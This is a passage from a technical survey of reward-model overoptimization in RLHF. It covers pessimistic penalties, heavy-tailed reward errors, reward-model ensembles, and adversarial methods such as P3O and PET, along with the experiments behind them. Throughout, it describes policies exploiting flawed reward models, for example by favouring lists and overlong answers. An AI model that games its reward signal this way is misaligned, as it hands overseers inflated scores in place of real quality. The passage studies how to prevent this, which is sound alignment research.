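*Pointwise or Pairwise* contains a pessimistic rule with the square-root form of the penalty. For policies that give one fixed answer to each prompt, the rule maximizes

$$\mathbb E_x\big[\hat f(x,\pi(x))\big]-\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi)-1},\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\hat f$ is the fitted reward and $\gamma$ bounds its root-mean-square error after subtracting each prompt's average under $\pi_0$. For such policies $C(\pi)-1$ is the chi-squared divergence, and the regret against the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most $2\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi^*)-1}$. The paper proves this by subtracting the reference average and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, as in the derivation above.

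That paper assumes a known reference policy, a known $\gamma$, and numerical rewards instead of comparisons. It allows a kind of misspecification in which the true reward is a member of the class plus an unknown term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in every gain, so it does not affect a learner that fits differences between responses to the same prompt. A learner that fits the raw scores has to include it in $\gamma$. The proof of the pessimistic bound uses only the size of $\gamma$, so the bound also holds when the misfit depends on the response. Fitting differences would not remove that kind of misfit, which includes $r_1$'s error on $c$.

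### Heavy-tailed errors

The exponential-moment limit fails if large overestimates are too common under the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every decaying exponential in $t$. If the reward model's overestimates are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then $\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^{-\bar u/\eta}]$ is infinite for every $\eta$, so no KL weight gives a finite allowance.

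Kwa and colleagues prove the stronger result that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. When the true reward is light-tailed, these policies end up no better than the reference policy. The construction takes the responses whose learned reward exceeds $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. The average learned reward rises by at least about $c$, while the divergence is roughly $(c/t)\log(1/q_t)$, where $q_t$ is the original probability of exceeding $t$. A heavy tail makes $\log(1/q_t)$ grow more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows.

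Suppose that the reference policy's responses have an overestimate above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for $t\ge1$, and take $c=10$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability above $t$ | Added overestimate | KL | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 15 | 0.15 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | about 15 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |

As $t$ grows, a KL penalty constrains this policy less and the chi-squared penalty constrains it more. The chi-squared bound needs only a finite mean square, which this distribution has. If the tail probability fell as $t^{-2}$ or more slowly, the mean square would be infinite and that bound would fail too. With a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence of the same construction approaches 10 instead of zero.

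In a matching positive result, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without bound if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice, and they show that a plausible substitute, an error that averages zero at every level of true reward, is not enough. Suppose the true reward is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when the true reward lies between $-1$ and 1, and zero otherwise. This error meets the substitute condition and has a light tail. Yet among responses with a very high learned reward, the average true reward approaches zero, the same as for the reference policy, because almost all of those responses are mediocre ones with a large error.

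Evidence that current reward models have heavy tails is weak. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in learned reward. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the test measured the tail of the scores instead of the tail of the errors.

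Kwa and colleagues also point out that the low-divergence policies in their theorem are not the only ones with a high penalized reward, so training need not find them. A bounded reward model prevents the failure, and a model with finitely many possible inputs is strictly bounded. But bounding the reward doesn't solve the running example, where $r_1$ never exceeds 2 and the learner still gives $c$ about 75 percent of the time with a KL weight of 0.2.

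### Good responses that the penalties rule out

Divergence penalties don't use the fitted reward's ability to generalize. If $c$ were really worth 2, $r_1$ would be exactly right, and the learner with $\varepsilon=0.4$ would still pick $b$ and lose 1. The penalty also treats responses with the same reference probability alike, however well the class predicts their rewards. In the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, $a_4$ is the best response but does not appear in the log. A learner using the ellipsoid chooses it, but a chi-squared penalty computed from the log would rule it out for any positive $\varepsilon$. The penalty would also rule out $a_4$ in the variant where its reward is $-3$ and the learner using the ellipsoid still chooses it.

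The effect is less severe for language models than the tiny probability of any particular long answer suggests, because a policy can raise the probability of many similar responses at once. A policy that always gives one response with a reference probability of one in a million has $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of about 1,000 and could not pass. Best-of-16 sampling makes no response more than 16 times as likely, and its $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 2.7 if no two scores tie. The allowance is then $2.7\varepsilon$, however improbable each response is. The penalty rules out policies that concentrate on a kind of response that the reference policy almost never gives.

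Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, raise a related objection. Methods that stay close to the initial model may overlook policies that differ from it even when the data cover those policies well. Preference datasets often contain responses from other models, and divergence from the initial model is then a poor measure of coverage. In one of their problems with three responses, the log covers the best response well and contains a single comparison with a bad one. The bad response wins that comparison with a probability of at least 10 percent, in which case DPO, several other methods, and $\chi$PO with weights up to $1/3$ all lose more than 0.15. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Huang and colleagues, which assumes that the logged responses come from the initial model.

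When the data have a different distribution $\mu$, the Cauchy-Schwarz argument still works, and the penalty becomes

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a))^2}{\mu(a)}}.$$

Suppose the initial model gives each of three responses a third of the time, while their shares of the log are 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. If the penalty is computed with the initial model's probabilities, it is $1.4\varepsilon$ for always giving any one of the responses. Computed with the log's shares, it rises to $6.7\varepsilon$ for always giving the response that is rarest in the log and $3.5\varepsilon$ for always giving the most common one.

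This version also works on the original running example, in which the reference policy always answers $a$ and the log contains only comparisons of $a$ with $b$. The penalty is $2\varepsilon$ for $b$ and infinite for $c$. Even if $r_1$ is the only reward in the class, the learner answers $b$ for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.5.

A designer who trusts the reward model within some wider margin can soften the ban on new responses by combining two limits. If the mean square of $u$ on the log is at most $\varepsilon^2$ and $|u|$ is at most $B$ everywhere, the penalty is no larger than the smaller of the penalties from each limit alone. A response that never appears in the log then has a penalty of at most $2B$ instead of infinity, and the learner can choose it if its estimated gain exceeds $2B$. In the running example, $B$ must be at least 2 to allow for the error of $r_1$ on $c$. With $B =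 2$, the penalty for $c$ is 4, twice its estimated gain.

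## Whether pessimism still limits overoptimization

When the confidence set contains the true reward, a pessimistic learner's loss depends only on how well the logged data cover the comparator policy. Otherwise, the loss also depends on how far the pessimistic estimate for the learner's chosen policy exceeds that policy's true value. This overestimate tends to grow with stronger optimization because the learner chooses the policy for its high estimate.

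### The decomposition for any reward in the set

Write $G^*(\pi)$ for the true gain of $\pi$ over the reference policy, $\mathcal S$ for the confidence set, and $\hat V(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal S}G_r(\pi)$ for the guaranteed gain. Let $\tilde r$ be any reward in the set. Adding and subtracting terms gives

$$\begin{aligned}G^*(\pi)-G^*(\hat\pi)=\;&\underbrace{G^*(\pi)-G_{\tilde r}(\pi)}_{\text{underestimate of the comparator}}+\underbrace{G_{\tilde r}(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)}_{\text{width at the comparator}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\hat\pi)}_{\le 0}\\&+\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-G_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)}_{\le 0}+\underbrace{G_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)-G^*(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimate of the learned policy}}.\end{aligned}$$

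The learned policy $\hat\pi$ has the highest guaranteed gain, and the minimum over the set cannot exceed the gain under $\tilde r$, so neither marked term adds to the loss. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the underestimate of the comparator, the width, and the overestimate of the learned policy.

If the set contains $r^*$, setting $\tilde r=r^*$ makes both errors zero, so the loss is at most the width, as in the earlier guarantee. If the set instead contains a reward whose largest error is $\varepsilon$, the loss is at most the width plus $2\varepsilon$.

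A small error on the log is much less useful than a small maximum error. The comparator does not depend on the data, so if the log covers it, the coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ of Zhan and colleagues bounds the underestimate of its value in terms of the error of $\tilde r$ on the log. The learned policy does depend on the data, so bounding its overestimate in the same way requires a small coefficient for every policy the learner might choose. A greedy learner needs the same broad coverage. Pessimism was supposed to remove that requirement, but it does so only for sampling error, not for approximation error.

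In the running example, the true rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are $(0,1,-2)$, the log contains only comparisons between $a$ and $b$, and the natural comparator always answers $b$. As the log grows, the confidence set excludes $r_3$ first and then $r_2$.

| Rewards in the set | Choice of $\tilde r$ | Answer | Underestimate of $b$ | Width at $b$ | Overestimate of the answer | Bound | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
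| $r_1,r_2,r_3$ | $r_2$ | $a$ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| $r_1,r_2$ | $r_2$ | $b$ | 0.2 | 0 | $-0.2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $r_1$ | $r_1$ | $c$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

When only $r_1$ remains, the confidence set has no width and gives the comparator its true value. The loss comes entirely from overestimating $c$, and comparisons of $a$ with $b$ cannot limit that overestimate.

### A reward that does not overrate what the optimizer finds

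The underestimate and the width add up to $G^*(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)$, in which $\tilde r$ no longer appears. We can therefore choose $\tilde r$ to suit the learned policy alone. If any reward in the set satisfies

$$G_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)\le G^*(\hat\pi)+\varepsilon,$$

then the loss is at most $G^*(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)+\varepsilon$. Taking the reference policy as the comparator shows that the learned policy is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the reference policy.

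This condition is much weaker than realizability. The reward can be wrong about everything else, and it can underrate the learned policy by any amount. In the running example, $r_3$ satisfies the condition although it ranks $b$ below $a$. However, such a reward lowers the guaranteed gain of good comparators, as in the first row of the table.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) state in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that if the learner optimizes the lowest score from a panel of reward models, one member that does not overestimate the true reward is enough to prevent overoptimization. They take the minimum separately for each response, which protects against more errors than taking it over whole policies.

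Suppose that $c$ and another response $d$ are both worth $-2$. One reward model scores $c$ at 2 and $d$ at $-2$, and another does the reverse. A policy that gives each response half the time has a gain of 0 under both models, so the minimum over whole policies overrates it by 2. Taking the minimum separately for each response gives the correct value of $-2$, because it needs only one model that scores $c$ correctly and one that scores $d$ correctly, and these can be different models. This extra protection makes the learner more cautious, and in the example of Hanneke and colleagues it left the learner with no basis for choosing.

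The log cannot confirm that either version of the condition holds, because two truths that differ only on $c$ produce the same labels.

### How much error a search can find

For a learner that picks the best-scoring of $K$ candidates, Afrin and Shihab limit the overestimate with a short proof. Let $z_k$ be the error of a panel's average score on candidate $k$, after subtracting any offset that is the same for every response to the prompt. Suppose that for some number $v$ the errors satisfy

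$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2v/2}\quad\text{for every }\lambda.$$

Errors with this property are called sub-Gaussian, because their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials, so for any $\lambda>0$

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_k z_k\big]\le\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big]\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

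Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$ makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The selected candidate's error is at most the largest error, so its score overstates its quality by at most this amount on average, apart from the offset.

The selected candidate may also be worse than the best one available. Because it has the highest score, its quality plus its error is at least the best candidate's quality plus that candidate's error. The loss in quality is therefore at most the selected candidate's error minus the best candidate's error, and the average of this difference is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$.

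The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 16 candidates to 1,024 raises it by 58 percent. Afrin and Shihab show that this rate is exact for the largest of many independent normal errors, but the loss in quality can be much smaller than its bound. In their simulations with normal errors, the average loss never exceeded 12 percent of the bound.

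For a panel of $J$ models with normal errors, $v$ is $V+U/J$, where $V$ is the variance of the shared error and $U$ is the variance of each model's individual error. Suppose the standard deviations of these errors are 0.3 and 0.6, respectively. With 64 candidates, the bound on the overstatement is 1.9 for a single model, 1.2 for the average of five and 0.87 for the average of infinitely many. Averaging more models reduces the effect of their individual errors, but the overstatement from the shared error still grows with the number of candidates.

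The assumption about the tails matters more than the variance. Suppose the reference policy in the running example gives $c$ one percent of the time, and the error of $r_1$ is 4 on $c$ and 0 otherwise. In 47 percent of sets of 64 candidates, $c$ is present and maximizing $r_1$ selects it, so the average overstatement is 1.9. Using the error's variance, 0.16, as $v$ gives a bound of about 1.2, which is too low. A valid $v$ for this error is about 1.7, which gives a bound of 3.8. Afrin and Shihab warn that estimating the covariance of the errors does not establish the tail condition.

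Their bound covers the average score and other fixed weightings of a panel, but not the minimum score. It extends to a search that chooses new candidates based on earlier scores, provided the tail condition still holds at each step given everything seen so far. It does not cover reinforcement learning in which the policy keeps changing and the condition fails, for example because the policy concentrates on responses that the panel overrates.

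### Experiments with ensembles

Experiments on overoptimization need something to stand for the true reward. Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that had supplied their training labels, the "gold" model, to judge the results as well. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward follows a curve that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write as

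$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls back to its starting value at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the learned reward model and the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that they varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size, and Aouad and colleagues note that they did not identify an explicit law for the dependence on data.

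This test probably involves misspecification as well as scarce data. The learned models had at most half as many parameters as the gold model, so probably none of them could reproduce it exactly. But the test used no human annotators, so it leaves out misspecification caused by disagreement among people.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. They also report that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length. We would expect this from a limited reward class, since a model that can't represent what makes a long answer good may represent length instead. But a tighter KL budget had the same effect, so model size alone does not explain it.

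Coste and colleagues also used simulated labels. They trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization. The researchers note that the mean is not conservative, because a policy can still exploit one model that overrates a response even if the others score it correctly.

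Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels instead, so their tests may include every source of misspecification described earlier. They compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining to ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They used a larger reward model as the judge to measure win rates against the starting model.

| Reward used to pick the best summary | Win rate over the starting model |
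|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning only | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90% |

These figures are for the mean score and the largest ensemble members, which had 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than picking the best of several samples did, and the judge's scores sometimes fell during reinforcement learning while the trained objective kept rising. This happened most often with single models and often with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, it happened only at the smallest model size.

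The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on that data. Ensembles still did better than single models, but the evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning.

They also identified several changes in the responses that no ensemble prevented. On the chat assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 percent for the ensemble and for three of its members. In the preference data the share was about 8 percent among both preferred and rejected answers, so the models probably did not learn this from annotators who favoured lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. The longest sequence of characters shared by both texts in the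 same order, with gaps allowed, also doubled. The data contained a slight preference for longer summaries, which the reward models extended far beyond the lengths in the log. When the reward measured factual consistency, every member led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

If every member of an ensemble overrates lists, the ensemble fails the one-sided condition, but the reward class may still satisfy it. The ensemble contains only a few rewards that fit well, while the version space contains every reward in the class that fits nearly as well as the best one. Suppose we add the true reward to the class in the running example. It fits the comparisons of $a$ with $b$ exactly as well as $r_1$ does, yet five training runs that share a tendency to extrapolate length could all return $r_1$. Pessimism over the five models would then choose $c$, which pessimism over the whole version space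 would avoid.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation fits this account. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate the same way.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the usual ways of combining an ensemble from a single formula. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), the learner has a distribution $p$ over the reward of each response, and an adversary can replace it with another distribution $Q$ at a cost of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence. The worst case is

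$$\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows, because larger values penalize changes to the distribution more heavily, and it approaches the minimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues.

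Suppose ten reward models each give $b$ a score of 1. The table shows the combined score of $c$ when eight of them give it 2 and two give it $-2$, and when all ten give it 2.

| Rule | Eight models at 2, two at $-2$ | All ten at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 2 |
| Formula with $\beta=1$ | $-0.46$ | 2 |
| Formula with $\beta=0.2$ | $-1.68$ | 2 |
| Variance penalty with $\beta=1$ | $-0.08$ | 2 |
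| Variance penalty with $\beta=0.2$ | $-5.20$ | 2 |
| Minimum | $-2$ | 2 |

When two models give $c$ a low score, the mean still chooses $c$ and every other rule chooses $b$. When no model does, every rule chooses $c$. The adversary can reweight the models' scores, but it can't introduce a new one. With a small $\beta$, the variance-penalized score can fall below the lowest score in the ensemble, which no reweighting of the ten models could produce.

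This argument is mathematical and makes no assumption about why the models err. The paper stresses that the combined score is only as informative as the distribution behind it. Much work on reward models that represent uncertainty addresses only sampling error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such models, attributes the uncertainty to limited preference data.

The minimum can even do worse than the mean. Suppose five models' individual errors are independent and normal, with the same variance $U$ on every response. Taking the minimum then lowers every response's expected score by the same amount, about 1.16 standard deviations, which doesn't change their order on average. But the minimum of the five errors has a variance of about $0.45U$, compared with $0.2U$ for their mean, so it ranks responses more noisily. Taking the minimum helps only if the models disagree more about overrated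 responses than about the rest.

Experimental results are mixed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score across the ensemble worked worse overall, although conservative rules slightly outperformed the mean for smaller models on one task. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) recommends the minimum for an ensemble that needs less compute because its members are separate linear layers on one shared language model. Combining their scores can't correct for a feature that the shared model leaves out, because each member gives the same score to two responses with the same features.

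Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for choosing among answers to school mathematics problems, where an exact check shows each answer's true quality. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers for each problem, and panels of up to five reward models chose among them. On average, the panel of five chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of the chosen answer less. But no rule was reliably better than the plain mean at choosing correct answers.

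Selecting answers by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer on 10 percent of the 120 test problems, while always selecting the best available answer would have given one on about 37 percent. Differences between the selection rules were hard to detect because the generator was weak and correct answers were rare. The true quality of the answers was known, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the reward models' limits from the effect of scarce training data.

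In an earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab, averaging four models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would. If the errors of every pair of models are equally correlated, that correlation is about 0.56, and averaging any number of models would reduce the variance at most as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. The audit may understate the benefit of averaging, because its only outside measure of quality was another learned model, and the noise in a single measure counts as shared error.

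### Training the reward model against the policy

A learner can search the reward class for a reward that fits the log well and gives the current policy a low score. This comes closer to pessimism over the whole version space than sampling a few good fits does. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) does this with a preference function $p(y,y')$, the probability that annotators prefer response $y$ to $y'$. Such a function can represent cycles and other patterns that no Bradley-Terry reward fits, so it removes one source of misspecification.

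Comparing policies directly introduces a new difficulty, because pessimism can push the learner towards a response about which it has no data. The learner looks for a policy that does well against every opponent policy, under every preference function in the set. Suppose that $y_1$ always beats $y_2$ and the log has no comparisons with $y_3$. If the learner always answers $y_1$, the opponent can answer $y_3$, which always wins under the worst function in the set. The learner's best guarantee is a 25 percent chance of winning, which it gets by answering $y_3$ half the time.

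Gupta and colleagues therefore restrict the opponent to policies that the log covers. They prove that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies, for every covered policy $\pi$,

$$p^*(\hat\pi,\pi)\ge\tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

Here $p^*$ is the true preference function, $C\ge1$ sets how far the opponent may depart from the logged data, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the functions in the set disagree on logged pairs. With $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.0025$, the learned policy beats any covered policy at least 30 percent of the time.

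The theorem uses a confidence set large enough to contain the true preference function $p^*$, so it assumes that the class contains $p^*$. If the class does not contain $p^*$, the one-sided argument applies again. For any function $\tilde p$ in the set, the guarantee falls by the amount that $\tilde p$ overrates the learned policy against $\pi$.

Their practical algorithm, P3O, trains the policy and the preference function against each other. It replaces the confidence set with a penalty on the preference function for departing from the best fit. PRPO is the version for ordinary reward models. The theorem does not apply to either algorithm, because the training objective is only an upper bound on the pessimistic one. In their language-model runs, they also left out the term that keeps the opponent close to the logged responses, because the starting model was already similar to the policy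 that produced those responses.

With a fixed penalty weight, the tolerated misfit per comparison does not shrink as the comparison log grows. This inflates the confidence set, so a reward that differs from the best fit on unfamiliar responses can more easily stay in it.

Gupta and colleagues tested both algorithms on summarization and on the chat assistant task, with human preference data. They compared the algorithms with DPO, REINFORCE (a basic reinforcement learning method) and Nash-EMA, which learns a preference function but is not pessimistic. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged the results.

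- On summarization, DPO got worse with longer training, and P3O and PRPO did not. Their summaries settled near the average length of the preferred summaries in the log, while the other methods produced longer ones.
- On the assistant task, REINFORCE formatted nearly all its answers as lists. P3O and PRPO stayed closer to the log. Answers from REINFORCE and Nash-EMA were about 40 to 50 percent longer than theirs.

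Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles could not prevent these same habits. The difference suggests that the reward class did contain functions that fit the log well without favouring lists, and that a few separately trained models did not include them. At least part of the ensembles' shared error therefore came from ambiguity in the log, which pessimism can handle. The comparison is indirect because the two groups used different language models and training methods on the assistant task.

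The result also depends on the judge, and a judge that favors long answers can't be used to tell whether a method overrates them. On the assistant task, Gemini preferred Nash-EMA's long, list-heavy answers to those of P3O and PRPO. When Gupta and colleagues asked it to value concise as well as helpful answers, P3O and PRPO did far better against Nash-EMA.

On summarization, REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence than P3O and PRPO did, but produced longer summaries. KL divergence from the reference policy was therefore a poor measure of how much a policy exploited the reward model.

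### Pessimistic reward fine-tuning

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune the reward model once and then optimize a policy against it in the usual way. Their method, PET, repeats the following steps:

1. Draw $n$ responses to a prompt from a starting model, and pick the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower that response's score relative to a response from the reference policy.
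3. Keep the reward model's loss on the logged comparisons low.

Among best-of-$n$ policies with the same starting model, the one that chooses responses using reward $r$ has the highest value under $r$. Picking the highest-scoring response therefore optimizes the policy against the current reward, so no separate policy needs training at this stage.

Their theorem gives a loss proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and assumes that the class contains the true reward. They attribute errors in reward models to limited data. The theorem therefore covers only sampling error, but their summarization experiment used human labels and may include misspecification.

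For that experiment they used models with 1 billion parameters and trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning method for this task. They then used a larger language model to compare the summaries with ones written by people.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL | Win rate without KL penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
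| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, optimizing the ordinary reward model produced very bad summaries, and PET prevented this. The class must have contained rewards that had low loss on the log but gave those summaries lower scores. This is strong evidence that much of the overoptimization came from ambiguity that the log did not resolve.

The gain over a KL penalty is much smaller. The pessimistic model without the penalty won 40.8 percent of comparisons with human summaries, and the ordinary model with the penalty won 40.2 percent. In direct comparisons, the PET policy beat each of six baselines between 50.1 and 72.0 percent of the time. Adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic model made its results worse, as we would expect if pessimism and the penalty have partly the same effect.

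With best-of-$n$ sampling, by contrast, the ordinary reward model's win rate rose from 28.4 percent at 16 samples to 34.2 percent at 128, so overoptimization had not set in. PET raised the win rate at every $n$, but its advantage fell from 9.8 percentage points at 16 samples to 2.6 at 128. PET improved the ranking of ordinary responses here, where there was no visible collapse to prevent.

Xu and colleagues also ran a test in which the model had to continue a movie review with positive sentiment. One language model both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the true reward was known. They cut the dataset to about a quarter of its usual size to make data scarce. PET scored 98.3, against 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. This is the clearest test of scarce data among the experiments with adversarial training, but the reward class may still have been too limited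 to reproduce the labelling model exactly.

The theorem could not explain the PPO result even if the reward class contained a correct model. It compares only best-of-$n$ policies, and Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model against 64 samples at a time. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model it samples, by a bound that Eisenstein and colleagues cite. PPO reached a divergence of 114 from the reference policy, and the pessimistic reward model still gave useful scores at that distance.
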